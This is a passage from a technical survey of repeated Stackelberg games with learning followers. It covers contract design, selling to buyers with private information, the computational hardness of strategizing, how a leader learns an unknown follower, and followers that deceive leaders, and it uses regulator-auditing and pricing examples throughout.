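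Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, because the worker drops from one action to the next once the pay stops. They prove that no other sequence of shares does better against a mean-based worker. Such a worker responds to the average share over the whole past, so paying early keeps that average high for as long as possible. The employer can find the best contract by checking each pair of thresholds at which the average might start and finish. If a project can end in more than two ways, the employer can also vary which results it rewards. In one such case, doing so earns the employer at least 0.764 per round, while the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753.

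Both sides can gain from a free-fall contract, as these illustrative numbers show:

| Effort | Value of output | Cost to the worker | Lowest share that induces it | Employer's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Medium | 4 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.8 |
| High | 8 | 6.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The best fixed contract pays 10 percent, which just covers the worker's cost. High effort would create more value, but the worker's share would have to be so large that the employer would end up with less. With a free-fall contract, the employer offers 90 percent for 800 rounds and nothing for the next 100. The worker gains 880 and then loses 250 by making a medium effort without pay, so it ends with 630 instead of 0. The employer earns 1,040 instead of 810, because in the unpaid rounds it recovers part of what it spent on high effort.

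A no-swap-regret worker would cut its effort soon after the pay stopped, so the employer would have no reason to offer more than 10 percent, and the worker would earn nothing. A learning rule that protects the follower better can therefore leave it worse off. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that in some games with n actions, the best free-fall contract multiplies the two sides' combined payoff by a factor proportional to n and the worker's payoff by a factor proportional to log n.

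All of these gains require the employer to know roughly when the game will end. In the example with 1,200 rounds, the employer is ahead of the best fixed share only if the game ends between rounds 600 and 1,500. The worker stops making an effort after round 1,200, and to profit again the employer would have to rebuild the average share, which costs more the longer the history is. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, for any given percentage gain over the best fixed share, if the range of possible end dates is wide enough, no schedule can guarantee that gain at every date in the range. Some smaller gain is still possible for any finite range if the employer could have gained with a known end date.

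### Followers with private information

Lin and Chen's ceiling holds when the leader has private information, as the adviser does, but it can fail when the follower has some. The selling problem of Braverman and colleagues shows why. A seller offers one item per round to a buyer who values it at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. Only the buyer knows the current value. The seller earns an average of 1/4 per round from a fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1, and no other fixed price earns more.

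Suppose instead that the buyer has to decide whether to bid before seeing the price. The seller gives the item away in the first half of the game and charges 1 in the second half. The buyer runs a separate mean-based algorithm for each value:

| Buyer's value | Gain per purchase, first half | Loss per purchase, second half | When it stops bidding | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | two thirds of the way through | 1/4 |
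| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | at the end | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | at the end | 1/2 |

The buyer always pays 1 between the halfway and two-thirds points of the game, and pays 1 half the time in the final third. The seller therefore earns an average of 1/3 per round over the whole game.

The buyer has only two actions and no regret at any value, so it has no swap regret at any value either. The seller gains because the buyer pays a higher average price when its value is 1/2 than when it is 1/4, which no fixed price could achieve. At a value of 1/2, the buyer would have earned 1/6 per round instead of 0 if it had stopped bidding two thirds of the way through, as it did at 1/4. Swap regret does not capture this mistake because it only compares the buyer's play with replacing all of its bids at that value, including the profitable early ones.

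If the seller adds more bidding options, it can take almost all of the buyer's average value of 1/2 per round. A buyer that refuses to bid above its value loses less but can still be exploited. In this example, the seller can earn 7/24 per round by charging 1/2 at first and accepting bids of 1/4 after a third of the game. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2, because the low bid won nothing in the early rounds and its total payoff never overtakes that of bidding 1/2.

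As a remedy, Braverman and colleagues propose a learner that also has no regret toward the way it behaves at lower values, meaning that the buyer would not gain, on average, by acting as if the item were worth less to it. Truthful auctions satisfy the same condition, and none earns more from a single buyer than the best fixed price, so the seller's advantage disappears in the long run.

Mansour and colleagues found a general remedy for games with private information. Their measure, polytope swap regret, treats a complete plan, which assigns an action to every possible piece of private information, as a single action and allows swaps between plans. A learner that keeps it low holds the leader to V in the long run. As *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) notes, the leader can also guarantee V against any no-regret learner in these games, so V is exactly the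 most it can secure against a learner with low polytope swap regret. Mansour and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that a learner needs low polytope swap regret to hold the leader to V. Profile swap regret, described in the previous section, later provided a necessary and sufficient condition.

### How hard it is to plan

An employer can compute the best free-fall contract quickly, but there is probably no similar shortcut for games in general. Suppose the leader knows both sides' payoffs, the follower's algorithm and the number of rounds T, and wants a schedule that earns nearly as much as the best one. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that if the follower uses exponential weights, no fast algorithm can find such a schedule for every game unless P = NP. An algorithm is fast here if its running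 time grows no faster than some fixed power of T. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. If P ≠ NP, any fast algorithm will, in some games, fall short of the best schedule by a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts.

The proof turns a travelling-salesman problem into a game. The leader's actions are roads between cities, and its payoff is highest when it plays a sequence of roads that visits every city once. If it enters or leaves a city too often, the follower switches to an action that gives the leader a payoff of zero.

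Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result from exponential weights to all mean-based learners whose γ shrinks fast enough, and to leaders that may randomize in every round. Their proof relies on the difficulty of finding a large independent set in a network of points and lines. An independent set is a set of points with no line between any two of them. In the corresponding game, the leader can prepare, activate a point or harvest a point. It earns 1 when it harvests a point and the follower plays the matching action, and 0 otherwise.

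Take three points in a row, A, B and C, with lines from A to B and from B to C. The follower can match a point, play a neutral action that always pays it 0, or play an alarm, which pays the leader nothing. There is one alarm for each line and each point. Preparation lowers the follower's totals for matching and for alarms. Activating a point raises the totals for matching it and for its alarms by 1 per round, while harvesting lowers only the total for matching it. A good schedule changes the totals as follows (the table leaves out the neutral action and the alarms for single points, which never rise above 0 here):

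| Leader's moves | Match A | Match B | Match C | Alarm A–B | Alarm B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare, 300 rounds | −100 | −100 | −100 | −150 | −150 |
| Activate A, 150 rounds | 50 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 |
| Harvest A, 50 rounds | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 |
| Activate C, 150 rounds | 0 | −100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Harvest C, 50 rounds | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leader earns about 50 from each harvest. If it activated B after A, the total for matching B would also reach 50, but the alarm for the line between A and B would reach 150. The follower would then play the alarm, and the leader would harvest nothing. The alarms for single points stop the leader from harvesting the same point repeatedly. To earn a lot, the leader therefore has to find many points with no lines between them.

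It could try to get around this by activating many points a little at a time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that this does not help, because one can find a large independent set from the action counts of any schedule that earns a lot. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish certain networks with a large independent set from others whose largest is at least 128 times smaller. The best schedule earns over three times as much on the first kind of network as on the second, so a fast planner whose schedules always earned close to the maximum could distinguish them.

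Planning is easy in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In each round, the leader works out the follower's current probabilities and plays its best action against them. This earns at least V per round, and no schedule can do much better because of the limit for constant-sum games in the previous section. In the network game, such a short-sighted leader would earn almost nothing, because neither preparing nor activating is worthwhile by itself.

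These hardness results concern the worst case. The number of actions in the hard games grows with the number of rounds, so the proofs do not cover a long game with three or four actions. The results also apply only to finding a schedule close to the best possible one. A leader may still beat V with a simple plan, such as a free-fall contract or the single switch from Up to Down, so a follower cannot rely on the difficulty of planning for protection. The network game also depends on exact payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether planning would stay hard if the payoffs had small random errors.

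## Theorems: learning how an unknown follower responds

The leaders in the previous two sections knew the follower's payoffs. A regulator often doesn't know what a developer gains by skipping a test or loses by failing an audit, so it has to set audit rates and observe how the developer responds. The easiest follower to learn about is truthful and short-sighted. It sees each commitment, plays its best response to that commitment alone, and ignores what the leader might learn from its choice.

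### Searching for a threshold

Suppose that the developer in the audit game still gains 1 from an unaudited skip but loses 2 instead of 3 from an audited one. Its threshold is then one third, and the regulator's best possible payoff is about −0.33. The regulator knows its own payoffs but not the threshold. If it announces a rate and the developer tests, the threshold is no higher than that rate. If the developer skips, the threshold is no lower. A binary search always tries the middle of the remaining range:

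| Release | Audit rate | Developer | Regulator's payoff | Loss compared with the best rate | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | tests | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0 to 50% |
| 2 | 25% | skips | −8.75 | 8.42 | 25 to 50% |
| 3 | 37.5% | tests | −0.38 | 0.04 | 25 to 37.5% |
| 4 | 31.25% | skips | −8.44 | 8.10 | 31.25 to 37.5% |
| 5 | 34.375% | tests | −0.34 | 0.01 | 31.25 to 34.375% |

Ten trials locate the threshold to within a tenth of a percentage point, but that much precision may not be worth the losses from the extra trials. The regulator loses 0.01 per release if its audit rate is one point too high, because it runs a few unnecessary audits, and about 8 if the rate is one point too low, because the developer stops testing. Over 1,000 releases, a regulator that stops after the five trials above and keeps auditing at 34.375 percent loses about 27 in total. Four more trials would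 bring it much closer to the threshold, but the developer would skip two more tests and the total loss would rise to about 33.

The regulator can reduce the number of skipped tests by approaching the threshold from above. It lowers the rate in steps of ten points until the developer skips, at 30 percent, then returns to 40 percent and lowers it in steps of one point until the developer skips again, at 33 percent. This search takes more trials than binary search, but the developer skips at most one test for each further decimal digit. Binary search needs 3.3 trials per digit, and the developer skips in half of them on average.

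### Searching among many strategies

A regulator with three actions, such as no audit, a review of documents and a full inspection, has to search in two dimensions. Its mixed strategies form a triangle with one action at each corner. The developer's expected payoff from each response is a weighted average of its payoffs at the corners, so straight lines divide the triangle into regions, each with its own best response. If the leader has more actions, the regions are flat-sided bodies in more dimensions, called polytopes. In each trial, the leader learns which region one strategy is in. Once it knows the boundaries, it can find its best commitment with the linear programs from the first section.

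In 2009, Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala published an algorithm for finding the boundaries. As Brown and colleagues describe it, the leader tries random strategies until it has a point in every region. It then runs binary searches along lines that cross from one region into another. Each search finds a point on a boundary, and enough points determine the whole boundary. The number of trials grows polynomially with the number of actions, provided no region is very small. But it takes about a million random trials to find a region that fills a millionth of the space, and the leader's best commitment may lie there. Binghui Peng and colleagues showed in 2019 that in some games the number of trials must grow exponentially with the number of leader actions.

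Security games have a structure that makes the search much faster. A defender divides its protection among n targets, and an attacker sees the division and attacks one of them. Both payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and on that target's protection. Peng and colleagues' algorithm for these games needs on the order of n³ trials. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues reduced this to roughly n in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022).

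They proved that the defender's best strategy, if it wastes no protection on targets the attacker would ignore, also leaves the attacker with the least to gain. Suppose the attacker responds to a trial strategy by attacking target y. The best strategy must give the attacker no more than it gets under the trial, so it must protect y at least as much as the trial did. Each response therefore rules out every strategy that protects y less.

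For example, suppose a defender divides one guard's time among three targets that are worth 4, 2 and 1 to the attacker when unguarded. If each target gets a third of the time, the attacker chooses the first, so the first must get at least a third. The defender next tries the center of the remaining strategies, which gives the targets 56, 22 and 22 percent. The attacker still chooses the first, so it must get at least 56 percent. The next center is 70, 15 and 15 percent. The attacker now chooses the second target, so the second must get at least 15 percent. Further trials converge on the best strategy, which gives the targets two thirds, one third and none of the time.

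### When the follower's type changes

A regulator may face a different developer with each release. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower's type is drawn at random each round and determines the follower's payoffs. In 2015, Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues studied security games with changing attacker types, but their defender knows the payoffs of every possible type. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, by Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), studies a leader who knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common each type is.

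They found that a leader that observes only the follower's actions may learn almost nothing from them. In their example, the leader has three actions, and its strategies form a triangle divided into many small triangles. In one small triangle, which the leader has to find, every follower type plays an action that earns the leader 1. Everywhere else, each type plays one of three other actions, and the leader earns 0. There are three equally common types, and their payoffs are identical except that these three actions are permuted. Whichever strategy the leader tries outside the small triangle it is looking for, it therefore sees each of the three actions a third of the time, which doesn't indicate in which direction that triangle lies.

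The leader can only try one place after another. Suppose there are a million small triangles. A trial at a point where six of them meet rules out at most six, so 41,000 trials rule out less than a quarter. If every triangle is equally likely to be the winning one, the leader has at least a 75 percent chance of having earned nothing by then. In general, the expected loss grows exponentially with L, the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. By the theorem, a game with on the order of 2^(2L) rounds has an expected loss of the same order.

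Bollini and colleagues conclude that vanishing regret is unattainable when the leader sees only actions, but strictly, their theorem rules out only learning in a reasonable time. With a fixed L, a leader in their example could eventually find the right triangle by trying every one, though they put the loss at the order of 2^64 for 32-bit payoffs.

The problem becomes manageable if the leader also learns the follower's type after each round. It can then keep a separate record of each type's responses, which were useless when mixed together. For any one type in the example, each losing action is the best response in a single region, and the three regions surround the winning triangle. The leader can find the boundaries between these regions and follow them to the triangle.

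Bollini and colleagues' algorithm for this case works in stages, halving a tolerance ε after each one. In each stage, the leader uses about 1/ε² rounds to estimate how common the types are and maps the regions of the common ones. The leader then discards every commitment that falls short of the best by more than a multiple of ε. Since the leader uses only commitments that survived the previous stage, it loses roughly ε in each of 1/ε² rounds, or 1/ε per stage. In the last stage ε is about 1/√T, so the total loss over T rounds is of order √T, and the average loss per round goes to zero. This bound holds when the number of leader actions is fixed. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, even if the leader knows each type's payoffs from the start.

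The result gives regulators a reason to collect information about developers' testing costs as well as their compliance, though developers may have an incentive to misreport those costs.

### Followers that are still learning

A follower that learns from experience may take a long time to react to a new commitment. Suppose the developer with a threshold of one third chooses whichever action has the higher total payoff so far, and the regulator has audited each of the first 100 releases. The total for skipping is then −200. The regulator now tries an audit rate of 30 percent, which is below the threshold. Skipping earns an average of 0.1 per release at that rate, so the developer keeps testing for about 2,000 more releases. If the regulator watched only the first 500, it would conclude that 30 percent was enough.

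To learn reliably how the follower responds to a strategy, the leader has to play it until the follower's behavior reflects it. Brown and colleagues prove that this can work, but how long it takes depends on the follower's regret guarantee. Some learning algorithms, such as online gradient descent, keep regret low over every sufficiently long stretch of the game, so they adapt even after a long history. Against these, a search that would take Q trials with a truthful follower takes a number of rounds polynomial in Q. Other algorithms guarantee only that total regret since the first round stays low. Each trial may then have to last long enough to outweigh the entire history, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially with Q.

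Brown and colleagues construct a game in which some mean-based learners require exponential time. For each leader action, the follower has one best response, which earns it 1. Only some of these responses benefit the leader, and the leader has to find out which. For every pair of leader actions, the follower also has a safety action that earns it 2/3 against either one and earns the leader nothing.

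Suppose the leader has played its first action for 100 rounds and then plays its second for n rounds. The best response to the second action has a total of n, and the safety action that covers both has a total of 2(n + 100)/3, so the follower prefers the best response only once n exceeds 200. The third action then takes 400 rounds, the fourth 800, and so on. At this rate, the leader needs about 100,000 rounds to see the responses to ten actions and about 100 million for twenty. The proof uses a growth factor of 3/2 instead of 2 because the follower may switch slightly before the totals cross.

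In the same game, a leader facing any no-swap-regret learner needs only a polynomial number of rounds. Such a learner judges each action by the rounds in which it played that action. While the leader plays its first action, the learner can play a safety action only occasionally, because the best response earns 1/3 more, so the learner has few rounds by which to judge the safety action. When the leader moves to another action, a moderate number of new rounds is enough to outweigh those earlier ones and make the learner switch.

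Mean-based learners react slowly, and a leader that knows the follower's payoffs can sometimes use this delay to earn more than V. The same delay may keep a leader that doesn't know the payoffs from finding its Stackelberg strategy in any realistic amount of time.

### Knowing how the follower learns

Brown and colleagues' positive result assumes that the follower's regret is low at every point in the game, and some assumption of this kind is necessary. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, construct two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. For any algorithm the leader uses, some no-regret follower makes the leader fall short of V by a fixed amount per round in one of the games. A follower that needs low regret only over the whole game can respond to a short trial of a strategy as if it had the other payoffs. A trial long enough to prevent this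 would take up a fixed share of the game, so testing a poor strategy would substantially reduce the leader's total payoff.

The leader can do better if it knows something about the follower's update rule. Zhang and colleagues consider games where each player has two actions and the follower always shifts probability toward the action that would have done better against the leader's last strategy. In the audit game, a developer using exponential weights does this if it learns the audit rate after each release. A developer that has been through 100 audits may take 2,000 releases at an audit rate of 30 percent before it is likely to skip testing, but its probability of skipping starts to rise after the first release. A regulator that can observe this probability, and not only whether the developer tested, can run a binary search with one release per trial.

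The regulator then adds a safety margin to its estimate of the threshold, as it would to a known threshold. If the developer's total regret is of order √T, the regulator's total loss with the best margin is of order T^(3/4).

Zhang and colleagues also show how to handle followers with more actions, if the leader knows the exact update rule and step sizes. The leader can then infer the follower's payoffs from how much its action probabilities change. For example, if a developer using exponential weights doubles its odds of skipping after an unaudited release and cuts them to a quarter after an audited one, it must lose twice as much from an audited skip as it gains from an unaudited one, so its threshold is one third. If the updates contain random noise, the leader has to repeat each observation many times. It can keep its loss from this repetition to order T^(2/3), which is less than its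 loss from the safety margin.

A leader that doesn't know the update rule may have a machine-learned simulator that predicts the follower's behavior. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, prove that a good simulator can reduce the search from exponential to polynomial time, even counting the rounds played against the simulator. The leader can start each simulated trial with an empty history, so earlier trials don't slow down later ones. If the simulator's recommended strategy earns δ less per round than the true optimum, the leader can get within δ + ε of V, where ε is the error it allows in its own search.

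That result assumes the simulator is accurate. A leader with a prediction of unknown quality can sometimes test it with a few trials. In one of Handina and colleagues' examples, the leader's first action earns it 0, and its second earns it 1 if the follower cooperates and −10 otherwise. The follower cooperates if the leader plays the first action at least two thirds of the time, but the predicted threshold is 70 percent. Following the prediction earns the leader 0.30 per round, compared with 0.33 at the true threshold. To check the prediction, the leader can try 65 and 75 percent. If the follower cooperates only at 75 percent, the true threshold lies between the two and the prediction is close enough.

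This check does not work in every larger game. Handina and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee, in every game and against every no-regret follower, both a payoff near V when the advice is good and no regret for the leader when it is bad. In some games, confirming that a recommended strategy is close to optimal takes about as long as searching for one without advice.

### Followers that look ahead

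A follower that cares about future rounds may give a misleading response on purpose. In the binary search above, the developer would gain 0.25 by skipping the test when the audit rate is 25 percent. If it tests, the regulator tries 12.5 percent. If it tests again and the regulator settles on that rate, the developer can skip every later test and gain an average of 0.625 each time. By testing in both trials it gives up 0.875, which it recovers within two releases.

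The remedy proposed by Haghtalab and colleagues is for the leader to wait before it acts on what it observes. Suppose that the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that it values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is less than 1. Everything that happens D or more rounds from now is then worth at most

γ^D / (1 − γ)

to the follower today. If the leader uses each response only after D rounds, a misleading response cannot gain the follower more than this. The follower will therefore not sacrifice more than this to give one, and each response is at least close to a best response.

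With γ = 0.9, a delay of 70 rounds keeps the sacrifice below 0.01. A more patient follower, with γ = 0.99, requires 922 rounds. In the audit game, where the developer's payoffs span three points, a limit of 0.01 on the rescaled payoffs ensures that the developer responds truthfully unless the audit rate is within one percentage point of its threshold. A regulator that adds a safety margin slightly larger than one percentage point can ignore the remaining errors.

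The regulator can try the risky 25 percent rate on a single release, audit at 50 percent until the delay is over, and only then use the result. For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues group the trials into batches and show that the total loss is at most on the order of n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)), up to smaller factors. The follower's patience therefore adds to the loss but doesn't multiply the part that grows with T. If the leader doesn't know γ, it can run several versions of the algorithm with increasingly long delays and combine what they rule out, with a somewhat larger loss.

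All of this depends on the follower knowing the leader's procedure and expecting the leader to stick to it. If the developer suspects that the regulator will react early to a useful observation, the developer again has a reason to mislead. The delay is therefore itself a commitment, and whether the developer believes it may depend on how well the regulator has kept earlier commitments.

### Followers that forecast

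A follower may also have to respond before it knows the leader's current strategy. In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023), the follower forecasts that strategy in each round and best responds to its forecast. Its forecasts must be calibrated, which here means that over the rounds when it plays a given action, its average forecast approaches the leader's average strategy. For example, if the developer's forecasts average 20 percent in the rounds when it skips, the regulator must have audited about 20 percent of those rounds.

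Calibration is enough to keep the leader from averaging more than V in the long run, because it implies vanishing swap regret. In the rounds where the developer plays a given action, that action is a best response to each forecast, so it is also a best response to the average forecast, which calibration makes close to the leader's average strategy in those rounds.

The leader can approach V even if it doesn't initially know the follower's payoffs. It repeats each trial strategy until the forecasts have had time to adjust, uses the responses to search for a good region, and then commits to a strategy safely inside it. This requires forecasts that are calibrated over every sufficiently long stretch of the game, so that old rounds don't distort the responses to new trials. Haghtalab and colleagues give a forecasting algorithm with this property.

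However, the worst-case bound on the leader's shortfall shrinks very slowly, roughly in proportion to T^(−1/14), so halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many rounds. The paper also derives faster rates under stronger assumptions about how quickly the forecasts adapt.

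## Theorems: followers that mislead the leader or choose how to learn

The patient developer in the previous section misled the regulator for a few trials and then acted on its true interests, which the regulator could notice. A follower can also pretend to have different interests for the whole game, so that the leader never sees a response that contradicts the pretence.

### Acting as if one had other payoffs

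Suppose an employer and a worker together produce 1 per round, and the employer commits to the share the worker gets. The worker has an outside job that pays 0.1, so it would accept any share of at least 10 percent, and an employer who knew this could earn 0.9. But the employer has to learn what the outside job pays by making offers. If the worker refuses every offer below 99 percent, it behaves exactly like a worker whose outside job pays 0.99, and the employer's best commitment is to offer 99 percent. The worker's payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and the employer's falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

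Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, use a game with these payoffs to show that deception can multiply a follower's payoff by any factor if the follower's true outside option is small enough. Let M be the leader's maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself however the follower responds. The paper also shows that a follower can, by faking its payoffs, induce the leader to commit to x, with b as the response, exactly when u_L(x, b) is at least M.

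If the pair gives the leader less than M, the leader does better with the strategy that guarantees M, whatever the follower pretends. If it gives the leader at least M, the follower can answer x with b and every other strategy with the response that is worst for the leader, so that x looks best. A leader might detect this deception, because real payoffs divide the leader's strategies into flat-sided regions according to the follower's best response, and these responses may not. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always find a payoff table that induces the same outcome, and that it can compute the best such table in polynomial time. Since M is never more than the leader earns in a Nash equilibrium, deception can eliminate the advantage of committing.

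In the audit game, the developer gains nothing from this kind of deception. If it imitates a developer that tests at an audit rate of 10 percent, it has to keep testing at that rate, and testing always gives it 0. But suppose the developer also loses 1 point each time it is audited and its tests are in order. The true threshold is then one third, and at that audit rate each side loses a third of a point per release. If the developer behaves as if it would test at any audit rate, the regulator stops auditing and both get 0. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term "imitative deception", gives a similar case in which both players of a prisoner's dilemma gain from it.

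The leader loses in their main example. A ranger can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. The ranger gets 1 for a catch in area 1, 0.99 for a catch in area 2 and −1 for a miss. The poacher loses 1 if caught. What it gains otherwise depends on wildlife prices, which make it type A or type B with equal probability:

| Area attacked | Type A's gain if not caught | Type B's gain if not caught |
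|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

Against type A, the ranger does best to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 in either area, and the ranger earns 0.5 if the poacher attacks area 1. Against type B, the ranger splits its time equally and earns 0. A type-A poacher that behaves like type B therefore faces equal patrols and averages 1 instead of 0, while the ranger's average over both types falls from 0.25 to 0. Even if the poacher could invent any payoffs, it would earn only 1.005, because the ranger can guarantee itself −0.0025.

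The ranger can limit the damage by committing in advance to one patrol plan for each apparent type. Against apparent type B, it patrols area 1 slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B attacks area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff by about 0.005. A type-A poacher posing as type B would now also have to attack area 2, where it loses a third of a point on average, so it stops posing. The ranger averages about 0.2475, whereas the best single plan for both types gives it 0. Gan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal set of plans is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes computationally easy if the leader may randomize among plans for each type and must ensure that no type gains by posing as another.

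### Deceiving a leader one doesn't know

The follower in these examples has to know what the leader wants to choose its false payoffs well. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* that the follower can find this out by experiment. It acts on one set of invented payoffs, observes the leader's commitment and tries another set. For example, if it acts as though one of its actions were always best, the leader's commitment reveals which leader actions do best against that action. The follower can compute the best deception after a polynomial number of such trials.

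The method requires the leader to treat every trial as a new follower and to commit optimally against it. An online platform whose users can open new accounts might do that, but a regulator that deals with a few large developers would notice that the same company kept changing its behavior.

A leader can also be deceived if it ignores the follower's motives and simply learns which of its own actions pays best. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which the follower sees the leader's action before responding:

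| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Down | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

A truthful follower always plays Left, so the leader learns to play Up and the follower earns 0.1. If the follower instead answers Up with Right, the leader gets only 0.1 from Up and settles on Down, which earns it 0.2. The follower then earns 1 and loses only 0.05 each time the leader tries Up. A learning algorithm such as EXP3 does not protect the leader, because Down is better given these responses. In Yu and Chen's model, a follower that observes only its own payoffs cannot plan this deception, and its best strategy is to respond truthfully.

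A follower usually has to sacrifice something to deceive the leader, and *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) relates the leader's loss to how much deception the follower can sustain. Its model can represent two parties sharing a job whose size only the follower knows. Each side is penalized for its own work and for whatever remains undone. With one choice of parameters and a job of size 10, the leader wants to do 2 units itself and have the follower do 4. The follower would rather have the leader do all 10, which the leader would do if it believed the size was 50. So the follower makes the job look bigger by working harder than it would otherwise like to.

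Suppose that the squares of these deviations add up to at most C over T rounds, apart from a constant factor. Güçlü and colleagues prove that, as long as C is no more than T, the leader's total loss in the worst case must be of order C or log T, whichever is larger. They also give a simple estimation rule that achieves this. The leader's average loss per round therefore vanishes as T grows if C stays fixed, but not if C grows in proportion to T. The loss is hard to avoid because a leader accurate enough to tell two similar jobs apart gives a follower with the smaller job a reason to imitate one with the larger. Manipulation can even help a leader whose estimates are biased, if it happens to push them toward the true values.

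### What an uninformed player can still gain

In these models the follower exploits a leader that uses a fixed procedure. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) let both players choose their algorithms for the whole repeated game, and look for Nash equilibria in this choice. One player knows the payoffs and the other has only partial information.

The informed player can always obtain its Stackelberg value in some equilibrium. It plays its Stackelberg strategy every round, the uninformed player runs a no-swap-regret algorithm, and neither can do better in the long run. The uninformed player cannot always obtain the value it would have as leader. The following game is a simplified version of their counterexample. The informed player chooses A or B, the uninformed player chooses C or D, and the two games are equally likely. Each cell lists the informed player's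 payoff first:

| | Game 1, C | Game 1, D | Game 2, C | Game 2, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

If the uninformed player knew the game and could commit, it would play C in Game 1 and earn 1, and play D in Game 2 and earn 2, for an average of 1.5. When it doesn't know the game, no equilibrium gives it that average. The informed player always plays A in Game 1, so the uninformed player could average 1.5 only by reaching the same two outcomes. The informed player would then earn 0.1 in Game 2, but it could earn 1 by behaving as it does in Game 1. The uninformed player couldn't tell the difference, because its own payoffs are the same in both games.

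Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the less informed player has a hint that is almost always right. In some equilibria that player learns which game it is in but cannot benefit from knowing, because if it did, the informed player would stop revealing the game. If the less informed player gets the same information from an independent source, it can obtain the information's full value. A regulator that runs its own tests therefore has an advantage over one that infers everything from a company's behavior. When neither player fully knows the game, the one that starts with less information can overtake the other, for instance because its own payoffs reveal the game after one round.

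In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic result. They find that in most games a leader that doesn't know the follower's type can benefit from learning, even if the follower plans ahead. The leader commits at the start to a policy that sets its strategy in each round based on the follower's past responses. They count learning as effective if such a policy earns more than the best fixed strategy, even if it earns less than the leader could if it knew the follower's type.

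For example, a seller faces a buyer whose value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability and stays the same for two rounds. The seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61 but may randomize among them, and the buyer decides before seeing which price comes up. The best fixed strategy has an average price of 35. Buyers with values of 35 and 96 accept it, and the seller earns 23.33 per round. The seller can earn 26.17 per round by charging 61 in the first round and switching to an average of 35 in the second only if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 accepts immediately because it gains 70 in total by paying 61 twice and only 61 by waiting for the lower price.

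If the seller could charge 96, it would earn 32 per round by always charging that price, and no policy that adapts to the buyer could earn more. This illustrates a known result that a seller who can choose any price does best against a patient buyer by keeping the price fixed.

Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an exception. They draw the follower's payoffs at random and prove that the probability of effective learning approaches one as the number of possible types grows, provided that no leader action is always best. In their proof, the leader plays its best fixed strategy until the last round, then changes strategy only if the follower has responded throughout like a particular group of types. A follower outside the group would have to respond against its own interest in every earlier round to gain only in the last, so in a long enough game it has no incentive to imitate the group.

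The leader in this proof also gains in only one round, so its average advantage over the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a fixed shortfall per round relative to what the player would earn with full information, so the two results are compatible. Real conflicts of interest are not random draws, so the first result does not establish how often an actual regulator could learn effectively.

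### When the learner commits first

A learning follower can make its own commitment by fixing its learning algorithm before the game begins. If the other player, here called the opponent, sees the algorithm and plans around it, the learner is the leader and the opponent is the follower, even if the opponent moves first within each round. The worker that refuses every offer below 99 percent is a leader in this sense, because its pretended outside job has the same effect as a commitment to refuse.

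Such a demand is risky if the learner doesn't know the opponent's payoffs. If the employer has other costs of 0.2 per round, it won't pay 99 percent, and the worker has only its outside job. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies which algorithm a learner should commit to when it doesn't know the opponent's payoffs.

They describe each algorithm by its menu. Both players' average payoffs depend only on the share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurs. The menu contains every combination of these shares that an opponent can bring about in the long run, along with mixtures of those combinations. Once the learner commits to an algorithm, the opponent picks the outcome it likes best from the menu.

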